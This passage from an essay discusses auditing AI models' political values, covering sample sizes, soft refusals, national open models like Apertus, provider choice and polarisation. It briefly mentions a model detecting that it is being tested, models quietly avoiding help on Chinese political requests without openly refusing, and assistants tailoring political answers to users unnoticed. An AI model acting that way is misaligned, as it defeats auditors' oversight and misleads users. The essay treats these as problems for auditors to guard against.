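An auditor who sends a model 50 requests has a 61% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the auditor needs roughly 2,300 requests for each version of the model.

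Auditors also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An audit that searched only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have made the models look more cooperative in Chinese than they were.

A company could also recognise an auditor's account, or a model could detect a test. Auditors can reduce both risks by using ordinary accounts and realistic requests. They can keep the questions secret until the test is over and then publish them, so others can judge whether they were slanted.

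### National models and a choice of providers

Knowing a model's values is of limited use to people who have no alternative to it. Funding a public model is one way to provide an alternative. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus with open weights, training data and methods. Outside researchers can retrain parts of it to find out where a value came from, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so many people who approve of how it was made will still use something else.

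A model built in a country does not automatically reflect that country's values, as Haslett's team found with Chinese models. A government that wants local values in its model has to put them there deliberately and decide whose values to use. China's rules are one way to decide. A safer way would be to copy good public broadcasters, with public money, an independent board and published standards.

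Another approach is to keep several providers in business and let people choose, instead of building one balanced model for everyone. The argument for this is strong if Fisher and colleagues are right that no model can be fully neutral, because a single model's remaining slant would reach everyone. Its mistakes about a person would also follow them from one institution to the next. If there are several providers, users can compare answers and switch. But a large number of brands may not give users much choice if many products run on the same few models. Models from different companies also draw on a narrower range of values than people do, so even ten chatbots may not offer much moral variety.

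The usual objection is that people will pick the chatbot that agrees with them, and society will split into groups that no longer listen to each other. For this to happen, the models have to differ enough, people have to choose a model for its values, and that choice has to change what they think.

The first condition holds only partly, since even Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot, often gave left-leaning answers. The second is doubtful for most people, who probably use whatever is best, cheapest or already on their phone. Republicans became somewhat more interested in models that answered neutrally, which suggests that some want a fairer chatbot more than a partisan one. The third condition has the most support, from experiments with partisan chatbots, though those chatbots were far more extreme than any popular product.

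Research on news media is also somewhat reassuring. Andrew Guess tracked Americans' web browsing and found in 2021 that the online news diets of most Democrats and Republicans overlapped a great deal, while a small minority read mainly partisan sites. During the 2020 election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. A chatbot may be different because it answers one person in private and can respond to every doubt.

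A single provider can also sort people into like-minded groups. An assistant that remembers its users' politics and adapts to them could give two neighbours opposite accounts of the same tax cut. Users may not notice this adjustment, whereas they know when they have chosen Arya over ChatGPT. A regulator worried about such groups should therefore start by asking one popular assistant the same questions from accounts with different political histories.
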